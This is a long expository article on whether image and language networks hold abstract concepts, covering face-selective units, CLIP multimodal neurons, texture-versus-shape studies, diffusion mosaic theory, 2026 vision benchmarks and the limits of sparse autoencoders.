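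Dobs and colleagues found similar separation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories. As in the random networks, faces are a strong example of a more general pattern. But this network was explicitly trained to identify people, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would develop separate filters for faces without training that targets them.

In a 2024 study, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle trained a network with contrastive learning, which uses no category labels. The network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. After training on ImageNet photographs, it had groups of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. Disabling each group impaired recognition in a different way. The researchers argue that learning to tell varied pictures apart is enough to produce such groups, with no pressure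 to learn any particular category.

This comes closer than the 2012 study to showing that a network can learn a useful face representation without labels. But ImageNet contains many faces, so this doesn't show that the network could learn one without seeing faces.

### A concept or a region of shape space

A unit can respond strongly to faces and matter for recognizing them without representing the category "face." In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) argue that this is true of face cells in monkeys. They recorded the cells' responses to hundreds of objects and found that the responses to non-face objects predicted how face-selective each cell was. Features from networks trained on general objects explained this connection, but color and simple shape properties did not.

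On this account, a cell or unit responds to a direction in a space of general object features. Its response can be written as

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x measures one feature of the picture and each w is a fixed weight. Suppose x₁ measures how round something is and x₂ measures how many dark spots it has inside its outline. A chair has values of 0 and 1, a clock 4 and 1, and a face 3 and 3. The unit from the earlier example responds at 1 to the chair, so w₂ must be 1. It responds at 5 to the clock, so w₁ must also be 1. The response to a face must then be 3 + 3 = 6, which we can work out without ever presenting a face.

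This unit scores 0.5 on the selectivity index, although it only adds up roundness and dark spots. Real features are more complicated and more numerous, but the same argument applies. The unit may respond most to faces just because they lie furthest in its preferred direction among the pictures tested.

If so, something that isn't a face should be able to activate the unit strongly. A picture with values of 5 and 5 would produce a response of 10. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used an image generator to create pictures that strongly activated face cells in monkeys. People who rated these pictures didn't think they looked much like real faces. The researchers conclude that face cells respond to visual features common in faces, not to faces as a category.

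The "general" features may be less general than the name suggests if the object-trained networks learned from ordinary ImageNet pictures, since some of those features may have come from faces. A face-selective area could also code general features and still have a special role in perceiving faces. Stimulating such areas distorts how primates, including people, perceive faces but not other objects (The Transmitter, *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate*, 2026).

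### Whose face it is

Detecting a face and identifying it have almost opposite requirements. A perfect detector responds the same way to every face, so its response carries no information about whose face it is. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the network trained without faces was worse at detecting faces but slightly better at telling people apart. Its representations of different faces were also less similar, which hinders detection but helps identification.

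One unit can't identify many people by itself. Suppose two features describe a face, and one unit weights them by 0.6 and 0.8. A face with values of 5 and 0 and a face with values of 1 and 3 both give a response of 3. A second unit with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 gives responses of 4 and −1 to the same faces. The second unit distinguishes this pair but will give the same response to other pairs, so both units' responses are needed to determine both feature values. Face cells in monkeys behave similarly, and researchers have constructed very different-looking faces that produce the same response in a single cell.

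Networks trained to recognize people also spread information about identity over many units. In 2021 Connor Parde and colleagues found that a random 3 percent of the output units in such a network was enough to identify people accurately. Every unit carried substantial information about identity, but predicting the angle of the head required many units together.

General object features also carry some information about a person's identity. Zhao and colleagues trained new final layers to identify 1,000 people and left the rest of each network unchanged. The Caltech-256 networks, which had been trained on images without people, averaged 20 percent accuracy, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The ImageNet networks averaged 34 percent, but their training data probably included faces.

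Baek and colleagues report units in random networks whose response to faces stayed the same as the head turned from one profile to the other. Convolution and pooling might produce some of this tolerance without training. But they tested only ten faces at each of five angles and counted a unit as invariant if its response did not differ significantly between angles, so they could easily have missed moderate changes.

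### Upside-down faces and faces in objects

Turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder for people to recognize, and it affects faces more than most other objects. It keeps all the parts but changes their arrangement relative to the viewer, so psychologists often treat the effect as a sign that people process the configuration of a face as a whole.

In artificial networks, the inversion effect seems to depend on what the network has learned to tell apart. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found it in networks trained to recognize individual faces, but not in networks trained on objects, even when the training also included detecting faces. A network trained to distinguish models of car had trouble with upside-down cars, and a network trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones. An inversion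 effect therefore shows that a network has learned fine distinctions among things that usually appear one way up, but it is not specific to faces.

Zhao and colleagues seem to contradict this, because all five of their ImageNet networks recognized upside-down faces less often than upright ones, by 5 to 8 percentage points. But they measured whether the networks could detect a face, not identify it, and they had trained the final layer on a standard collection of face photographs, most of them upright. They also found little or no effect for objects, but this is not very informative, because the only possible answers were "face" and "object," and an upside-down truck still doesn't look like a face.

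Pictures of objects that look like faces, such as an electrical outlet with two "eyes" and a "mouth," can be used to test whether a representation depends on the arrangement of parts. People see faces in these pictures far more readily than the networks did. The ImageNet networks classified 13 to 20 percent of them as faces, compared with 5 to 7 percent of pictures of ordinary objects. In the networks trained on images without people or animals, the difference was 2 to 11 percentage points, and for two of the five it was not statistically significant.

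In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks. The networks that learned to categorize objects represented face-like objects more as people do. Only a network trained both to identify faces and to categorize objects relied on features such as "eyes" when it classified pictures of these face-like objects as faces.

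A face unit could respond to face-like objects either because it detects the layout of a face or because it adds up general features such as roundness and dark spots. Pictures with the right features in the wrong places would better distinguish between these explanations.

### Cells that change their code

Recent recordings from monkeys suggest that both accounts of face cells are partly right. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the two accounts. They represented each of thousands of pictures by the activity it produced in a layer of AlexNet. They then estimated each cell's preferred direction in that space twice, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to other objects. If cells use a single general code, the two directions should be the same.

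The two directions were uncorrelated over the whole response, but when Shi and colleagues divided it into short intervals, they found that the directions matched at first. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells switched to a different code, which they did not do for other objects. The early directions all pointed toward the part of the space where faces lie, which helps detect faces. The later directions varied from cell to cell, which helps tell faces apart. Faces reconstructed from the later activity also contained more information about identity.

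Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist who did not take part in the study, told The Transmitter that the two theories "were looking at the same thing" at different times. Johannes Fahrenfort, another outside researcher, was less sure that the switch marks a change from detection to identification and suggested it could reflect a change in conscious experience.

Units in an ordinary convolutional network can't switch codes in this way, because the network processes each picture in a single pass with fixed weights. The evidence favors the view that general features explain face-detecting units in these networks, since such units appear even with random weights and after training without faces. More specialized face filters develop when the training data contain many faces and the task requires fine distinctions, as in the network that learned to identify people.

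Strong selectivity and general features can also occur together in people. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) describes networks trained to predict activity in different areas of the human visual cortex. The network for the brain's main face area told faces apart better than the networks for other areas.

Results from brains may not carry over to artificial networks in detail. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* ranks categories by how strongly they engage selective features and finds only moderate agreement between the rankings for people and networks. A small set of mostly semantic properties explained the ranking in people, but no comparably small set explained the networks' ranking.

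## How far image networks go beyond surface detail

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP's image network that respond to the same person or theme in photographs, drawings and pictures of words. A unit that adds up roundness and dark spots can pick out faces in photographs, but that sum would not make it respond to a person's written name. The CLIP units are the strongest evidence that an image network can represent something more abstract than visual appearance.

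### Units that respond to pictures and names

One unit responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider." Another responds to the color yellow and to the written words "banana" and "lemon." By comparison, a person detector in InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

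Such units are common in CLIP. The researchers checked 50 units from the last convolutional layer of one version and could interpret 38 of them. Another nine responded to several unrelated things, and three made no sense to them.

The units are less specific than their names suggest. The "Spider-Man unit", for example, also responds to ordinary spiders. Goh and colleagues studied a Donald Trump unit by labeling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90 percent of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump, but it also responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. They therefore compare these units to topics, with the strongest response to the named person and weaker responses to related subjects.

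Most people whom CLIP recognizes have no unit of their own, and those who do tend to appear often in the training data. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, says in a companion article that the model can often identify photos of San Francisco, although the company's researchers never found a San Francisco unit. They suspect that many units carry this information together.

Some evidence suggests that the model uses these units. For several emotion words, the researchers raised the activity of the unit that seemed to contribute most while the network processed a blank image, and CLIP's score for the matching word went up. They also built a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories that used only about three units per category. Its top five answers included the right category 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing.

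Surface form still has some influence. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. When the researchers compared CLIP's activity for pictures of different words, the closest matches for "France" included "French," "Paris" and "Francis." In an older embedding learned from text, the closest matches were "Austria," "Belgium" and "Germany," which could replace "France" in a sentence.

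### Why captions connect unlike pictures

CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which produces a list of numbers. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, 32,768 pairs at a time. The loss rewards matching each picture with its own caption. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between the lists for picture i and caption j, the model gives the right caption a probability of

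p = exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ)

where τ is a small number that the model adjusts during training. The loss is the average of −log p, plus the same quantity for finding the picture that belongs to a caption. It is again a code length. A model that knows nothing needs 15 bits to identify one caption out of 32,768. If τ is 0.01, the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and all the others have 0.20, then p is 0.40 and the cost falls to 1.3 bits.

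Suppose a film still and a pencil sketch both have captions that mention Spider-Man. The text network tends to give the two captions similar lists. The image network can lower the loss by giving the two pictures similar lists too, even though their pixels have little in common. The caption plays the role that the next letter played for wx and yz in the small grammar. Many pictures contain writing that their captions repeat, so learning to read also lowers the loss.

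A network trained only on pictures has much less information to learn from. It could connect a face with a name only if the two often appeared in the same image, as on a film poster.

Goh and colleagues expected language networks to learn topics anyway, which would leave the image network to build visual counterparts, although the text network could in principle have dropped its topics instead. They also examined an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict captions word by word. Its features seemed similar, so the captions probably matter more than the exact loss function.

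### When a written word outweighs the picture

A unit that responds the same way to a pizza and to the word "pizza" can't distinguish between them. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5 percent, followed mostly by other small dogs. When researchers pasted the word "pizza" onto the photograph in eight places, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7 percent.

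They repeated this with other words on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In each case below, the text changed 7 to 8 percent of the pixels.

| Text on the picture | Wrong answer | How often it became the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

These figures overstate the effect of an arbitrary word, because the researchers searched for words that worked well. But "meow" is not the name of a cat breed, and dollar signs don't spell "piggy bank," so the errors come from associations in meaning rather than from matching the letters of a label. OpenAI reports that handwritten labels on real objects could also fool the model.

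People have a mild form of the same problem, called the Stroop effect. They are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink color of a word such as "green" printed in red. CLIP can't slow down for such images, and its error rate on them was very high.

### Texture against shape

A network trained to name objects may also rely on a cue that people would ignore. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these pictures with a program that repaints one picture in the style of another. The shape score is the fraction of answers matching either the shape or the texture that match the shape.

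Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22 percent of the time, and AlexNet 43 percent. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the category. This network chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The network's design therefore did not prevent it from using shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet pictures did little to encourage it.

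Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed the same year how little of a picture's overall layout ImageNet requires. They built networks called BagNets, which compute a score for every category from each small patch and then average the scores:

score for category c = average over patches of w_c · f(patch)

Here f(patch) is a list of features and w_c is a list of weights for the category. The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so rearranging them would not change the answer.

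A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2 percent of a standard 224-by-224 picture, had the right category among its top five answers 87.6 percent of the time. With patches half as wide, it did about as well as AlexNet. One of the best clues for the tench, a large fish, was a patch showing human fingers, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch.

This shows that a network can do well on ImageNet without representing how the parts of an object fit together. Ordinary networks may work differently, and the dog-head pathways in InceptionV1 suggest that at least some use the arrangement of parts. A 33-pixel patch can also contain more than texture, such as an eye or the tip of an ear with its outline intact.

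### Removing one cue at a time

A picture whose shape and texture conflict shows which cue affects a network's answer more, but not by how much. Suppose a cat shape adds 2.0 points to the network's score for "cat," and elephant skin adds 2.1 points to its score for "elephant," so it answers "elephant." If the margin is the same for every such picture, the network's shape score is 0 percent, even though it gives the two cues almost equal weight. With the texture removed, it would answer "cat" by 2.0 points to zero.

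To avoid forcing a choice between cues, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much recognition suffered in both networks and people. For example, turning a picture gray removes its color but leaves most of its outlines in place.

One study found that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture. Local shape means the outlines of small parts, such as the curve of an ear, rather than the arrangement of the whole animal. This is consistent with the BagNet results, because BagNet patches are large enough to contain such parts. The networks still depend on small regions, but mostly on the shapes within them rather than the texture.

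Newer training methods and designs, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, greatly reduced the reliance on local shape. Networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on color, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. One would expect these differences if networks learn whichever cue is most useful in their data.

Newer models also score much higher on the original conflict pictures. In 2023 Google researchers reported a shape score of 87 percent for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. But by the same reasoning as in the toy example above, a network that gives shape only slightly more weight than texture could score close to 100 percent.

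### Images built from training patches

An image network could produce a convincing picture of a face from a concept of a face or from well-matched fragments. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) shows that for some networks, fragments are nearly enough to account for the images they generate.

Diffusion models generate a picture by removing noise step by step, and this task has an exact best solution. For each noisy picture, the best guess at the original is an average of all the training pictures, weighted heavily toward those that resemble the noisy one. As the noise decreases, one training picture takes nearly all the weight. A model that solved the task perfectly would therefore only reproduce training pictures, so the originality of actual models must come from something that prevents them from reaching this solution.

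Kamb and Ganguli identify two such limits in convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the network decides each pixel from a window around it. The second is equivariance, which means that it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. The best guess for a pixel under these limits is

x̂ = Σ w_p c_p, with w_p ∝ exp(−‖x − ap‖² / 2σ²)

The sum covers every patch p at any position in the training pictures, and c_p is the patch's center pixel. Here x is the noisy window around the pixel, σ is the noise level, and a is the factor by which the noising process has scaled down the original. The weights w_p add up to 1.

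A small example shows how this produces new images. Suppose the training set has two pictures, each a row of 20 pixels, one all black and one all white. A model whose window covers the whole row ends up with one of the two. A model with a three-pixel window sets each pixel to the majority color in its window, so the left end can turn white while the right end turns black. A row is stable if every run of one color is at least two pixels long, and 8,362 rows meet this condition.

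The same happens with photographs, except that the patches contain pieces of eyes, sleeves or sky. The window also changes size during the process, so the result is a mosaic of patches at several scales. The researchers had to fit only the window size at each step to the trained networks.

They then compared the theory's output with the images that trained networks produced. For networks with only convolutional layers, the theory accounted for a median of 94 to 96 percent of the variation (r²) on four collections of small images, which included handwritten digits, clothing and celebrity faces. A formula that uses only stored patches and a rule for matching them, with no categories, could therefore predict most of what these networks produced.

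The remaining few percent could still matter, because large areas of light and dark account for much of the variation between pixels. A picture could match the theory well but still differ in a small feature such as an eye.

The theory fit networks with attention clearly less well, at about 77 percent on CIFAR-10. Attention isn't confined to a window, so it breaks the first limit. A network that connects distant regions can make them agree, for example by giving a shirt two sleeves, which a purely local process can't ensure. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps turn local mosaics into coherent objects, but their theory doesn't explain how.

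Large image generators use attention and learn from captions, so the mosaic theory may describe little of what they do. In 2023 Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos turned Google's Imagen, a diffusion model of this type, into a classifier by checking which label best helped it remove noise from a picture. Its shape score on the conflict pictures was 99 percent, slightly above that of people. Imagen differs from the small networks in size, training data and attention, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these caused the difference.

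### What current models misperceive

The leading models of late 2026 take both text and images and can reason at length before answering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 easy questions, some with pictures. In one question, the model sees several coffee mugs and must count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

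The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on four closely related versions of each question. Small error rates add up under such a rule. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text, probably because reasoning starts from what the model has extracted from the picture and can't easily restore a detail lost at that stage.

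The 73 percent is a share of the errors, not an error rate, and it depends partly on how many questions involve pictures. The researchers also kept a starting question only if any of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The results therefore show where models still make mistakes, but not how often they misread ordinary pictures.

Models scored lower on other tests from the same months. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, screened to remove any that a model could answer from the text alone. The best of eight models got 65.6 percent right when one correct answer in three tries was enough. The large difference from the other exam probably comes from the choice of questions and models, and it shows that a single score is weak evidence about visual perception in general.

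Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of systematic mistakes. Elorian, an AI company, built the HSS test with the data company Scale AI. One photograph shows a shelf of law books with enough gaps for two more, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. In another, horses pull a plough by taut chains, but all three models answered each time that the chains hung slack. Elorian chose these examples for display, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

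### Why abstract grids are a different test

GPT-6 Astra, which got the bookshelf wrong three times, has nearly perfect scores on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract visual reasoning. The test is a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Players receive no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. The games draw on basic ideas such as symmetry, inside and outside, gravity, and objects that pursue goals, but contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures.

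The score measures efficiency. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25 percent, for that level. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. By September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported that the model scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, where it could keep notes between turns, and 99.9 percent on a setup that also preserved its internal reasoning between turns.

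Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent with the second kind of setup, according to Faisal in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

These results are good evidence that the models have abstract concepts, in the sense that they can apply what they have learned to new situations. The scored games are new to the models and deliberately different from the public examples, so a model can't succeed by recalling a familiar layout. ARC Prize also observed GPT-6 Astra writing down a game's rules in its own shorthand and planning with them. Like Kepler's laws, such a rule is a short description that predicts what happens next.

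But a grid leaves the learner little perceptual work. Each frame has 4,096 cells in 16 possible colors, so 2 kilobytes are enough to record it exactly. Any two blue cells have the same value, and each has a definite position. In a photograph of steaming mugs, the model has to recognize that several faint, differently shaped patches are all steam, and then connect each patch with the right mug. In terms of the artificial grammars, the learner has to recover the lowest level of symbols from a photograph but is given them in a grid.

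A model can therefore fail the two tests at different stages. The ARC Prize Foundation found early evidence that perceiving the grid was not the obstacle. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1 percent with a program that supplied a suitable strategy, although it still had to interpret the same frames. GPT-6 Astra's two scores also differed widely because it retained different amounts of its earlier reasoning, not because the images changed.

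### Missing concepts and outweighed ones

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model lacks a concept. If removing a competing cue or changing the instructions restores the right answer without further training, the model must already have had what it needed. Written words cause this kind of mistake in CLIP, which misidentifies a Chihuahua when the image includes the word "pizza" but identifies it correctly without the word.

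In many texture errors, the model seems to have registered the shape too. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested models that accept both images and text on pictures whose shape and texture conflict. They could move the share of shape answers from 49 to 72 percent by changing only the wording of the prompt. A model that had registered only texture couldn't use shape on request.

A BagNet, by contrast, has no representation of how distant parts fit together. The purely convolutional diffusion models have a similar limit for parts that are farther apart than the size of their windows. CLIP's image network has a more specific limit, which involves non-Latin scripts. It recognized Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing and linked each script to the right part of the world, but Goh and colleagues found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It had units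 for some of those meanings, which responded to words in English, French, German and Spanish. It probably lacked the connection because its training captions were almost all in English.

The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* mostly point to models using concepts they have unreliably. Each of the five best models could solve every group of related questions given several tries, so they can't be missing the idea of a third letter or of steam.

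The bookshelf is harder to classify, because three models gave the same wrong answer every time. They may have detected the gaps but relied on the expectation that a long row of bound journals is full, or their image processing may have lost the gaps. Gradually widening the gaps in the photograph would show whether the answer ever changes. Training a probe to detect free space from a model's internal activity would be a more direct test, but only the companies that run these three models could do this.

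## Whether the concepts found belong to the network, the data or the measuring tool

Sparse autoencoders supplied much of the evidence for abstract features in Claude and for features in DINOv2 that detect animal parts. But a sparse autoencoder is also a statistical learner, which trains on another network's activity and stores what recurs there. A concept in its dictionary may reflect something the network learned, a pattern in the data that any network would pass along, or a combination it stored because that lowered the autoencoder's loss.

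### The objective and its best case

Let x be a layer's activity at one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry i, fᵢ is the entry's strength, and b is a fixed offset. An encoder computes each strength as a weighted sum of x and sets negative results to zero. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, as in the function that Olshausen and Field minimized to find edges.

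*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The researchers trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activity.

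One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the text that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge, and it also responded to the bridge's name in other languages and to photographs of it. The researchers had trained the dictionary only on text, so it could not have learned to connect pictures with words, and Claude must already have represented the two in similar directions. When the researchers raised the entry to ten times its maximum strength, Claude described itself as the bridge, so the direction also affected its output, at least at that strength.

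Entries were less specific when they activated weakly. The bridge entry activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and an entry for transit infrastructure did so on instructions about which holes to use when assembling parts. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure the opposite error, in which an entry stays inactive although its concept is present.

Frequency largely determined which concepts had entries. The researchers looked for entries for individual cities, animals, foods and chemical elements, and counted an entry as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In a dictionary with N live entries, a concept was more likely than not to have an entry if it made up at least about 1/N of the training text. About 2 percent of the smallest dictionary and 65 percent of the largest were dead, which left roughly 1 million and 12 million live entries.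 The thresholds were therefore roughly one occurrence per million tokens and one per 12 million. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live entries. The largest dictionary had entries for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all, so a concept missing from a dictionary may still be in the network.

### Frequent combinations with entries of their own

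Frequency also affects what a dictionary entry represents. Suppose a network has three features, A, B and C, in perpendicular directions, and each is either absent or present at strength 1. A and B often occur together, though each also occurs alone, and C is rare. A dictionary with room for three entries could store A, B and C, or it could leave out C and store A, B and the combination A + B.

When A and B occur together, separate entries add 2λ to the penalty. The combination has length √2, so a single entry for it adds only 1.41λ. If λ is 0.2, the combined entry saves about 0.12 each time. Leaving out C adds 1 to the squared error whenever C occurs but avoids a penalty of 0.2, for a net cost of 0.8. The dictionary without C therefore has the lower loss if A and B occur together more than about seven times as often as C. (This ignores a small reduction in strengths that the penalty also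 causes.)

This resembles byte-pair encoding, which also gives a frequent pair its own symbol. A researcher who looked at the text that activates the combined entry would find a consistent pattern and could easily name it. That text would not show that the network represents A and B separately, or that C exists.

A larger dictionary has room for C, but also for more combinations. If A and B occur in varying proportions, separate entries for several mixtures can each lower the loss. In the extreme, a dictionary could store every distinct pattern of activity as its own entry. It would be very sparse but wouldn't show how the patterns are built from parts.

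In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the bias toward frequent features on artificial data. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and frequencies that varied widely, as in real models. All four types of sparse autoencoder they tried explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active for each input, recovered 43 percent.

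When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but a variant called BatchTopK recovered only three features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features that produced the activity.

### Splitting and absorption

A category and its members can share a dictionary's entries in ways that hide the category. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using words that start with a given letter, a category that is easy to check.

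One form is splitting, in which several narrower entries replace a broad one. In one dictionary, one entry responded to tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with capital "L." Splitting is fairly harmless if researchers can find all the parts, and Chanin and colleagues point out that the finer division is sometimes more useful.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the feature "starts with S" is present whenever the feature "short" is. An accurate dictionary would activate both entries for the word "short," but the loss is lower if the entry for "short" includes the "starts with S" direction and the general entry stays off. As in the example with A and B, this reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. Here, though, the dictionary doesn't have to drop another feature, and the reconstruction is just as good.

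Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features. One was present in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each. When the features were independent, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one. The common feature's entry stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the common feature.

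The same thing happened in Gemma with the word "short." An entry that seemed to detect words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means catching every case with no false alarms. It did not respond to "short," although the model could spell the word. A separate entry for "short" responded instead. That entry's direction was only slightly similar to that of a probe for initial S (cosine 0.12), but it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first entry normally did.

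Disabling the "short" entry had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When the researchers removed the part of the entry that pointed along the probe's direction, disabling the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore still represented the initial S, but in the entry for that one word.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no dictionary matched the probe's accuracy at identifying first letters. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their method probably underestimates the problem, because it requires one entry to have a much larger effect than any other.

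Absorption matters for abstract concepts because it can occur in any category with common members. An entry for "animal" might stay off for "dog," and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network's concept of an animal excludes dogs. The text that activates an entry most strongly won't reveal these gaps, because the entry is active in all of those examples.

### Dictionaries for untrained language models

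Networks with random weights can contain face-selective units, and a sparse autoencoder can find interpretable features in random language models too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the very start of training
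- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random ones of similar size
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept at the input and output
- a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

In the control, the same word had a different embedding each time it occurred, so the model had no consistent information about the text.

The researchers trained dictionaries on several layers of each version. For 100 randomly chosen entries per dictionary, a language model wrote a description of the entry based on examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that had activated the entry. The score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

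In the largest Pythia, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's were near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower relative to the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with size. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. Training the dictionaries on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where the researchers tried it. In one model, making the dictionary far smaller and sparser clearly worsened its reconstructions but hardly changed the interpretability scores.

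One example shows how a random network can score well. In the version that kept the trained embeddings, an entry near the last layer responded to the token "lat" in "latimes," "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov." The token always has the same embedding, and the random layers process it the same way each time. Other words in the passage change the result somewhat, but apparently not enough to hide the token. The entry detects a frequent string, although one might expect abstract features in such a deep layer.

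The data can also supply structure that remains after random processing. If activity is a sparse sum x = Dz, where D contains the features' directions and z their strengths, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, so the same few features are active but in different directions. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers can even make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the Pythia results.

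### Counting the tokens behind a feature

To find a difference that the interpretability score missed, Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each entry. They took the examples that activated the entry most strongly and calculated the share pₜ of its total activity that fell on each token t. The token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

An entry that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

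The average rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Training therefore produced features in later layers that responded to more varied tokens, as we would expect if they were more abstract.

Entropy alone doesn't show whether a feature is abstract, however. The control had consistently high entropy because its entries responded to many unrelated tokens. An entry for "make," "makes" and "making" can have an entropy of 1.6 bits even though it is tied to one verb. An entry that responds to "bank" only when the word refers to a financial institution has an entropy of 0, even though it depends on the meaning of the surrounding text. The measure also uses only the strongest activations, and it doesn't depend on whether the tokens are related in meaning.

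The entropy and the interpretability score are more informative together. In random versions of the largest model, entries that responded to a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had entries that responded to many different tokens and fitted their descriptions well. This suggests that training produces features that aren't just single tokens, although averaging the score over all entries can hide them.

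### Tests where training made a larger difference

Other experiments had found clearer differences between trained and random models. According to Heap and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found in 2023 that interpretability scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and others found that dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

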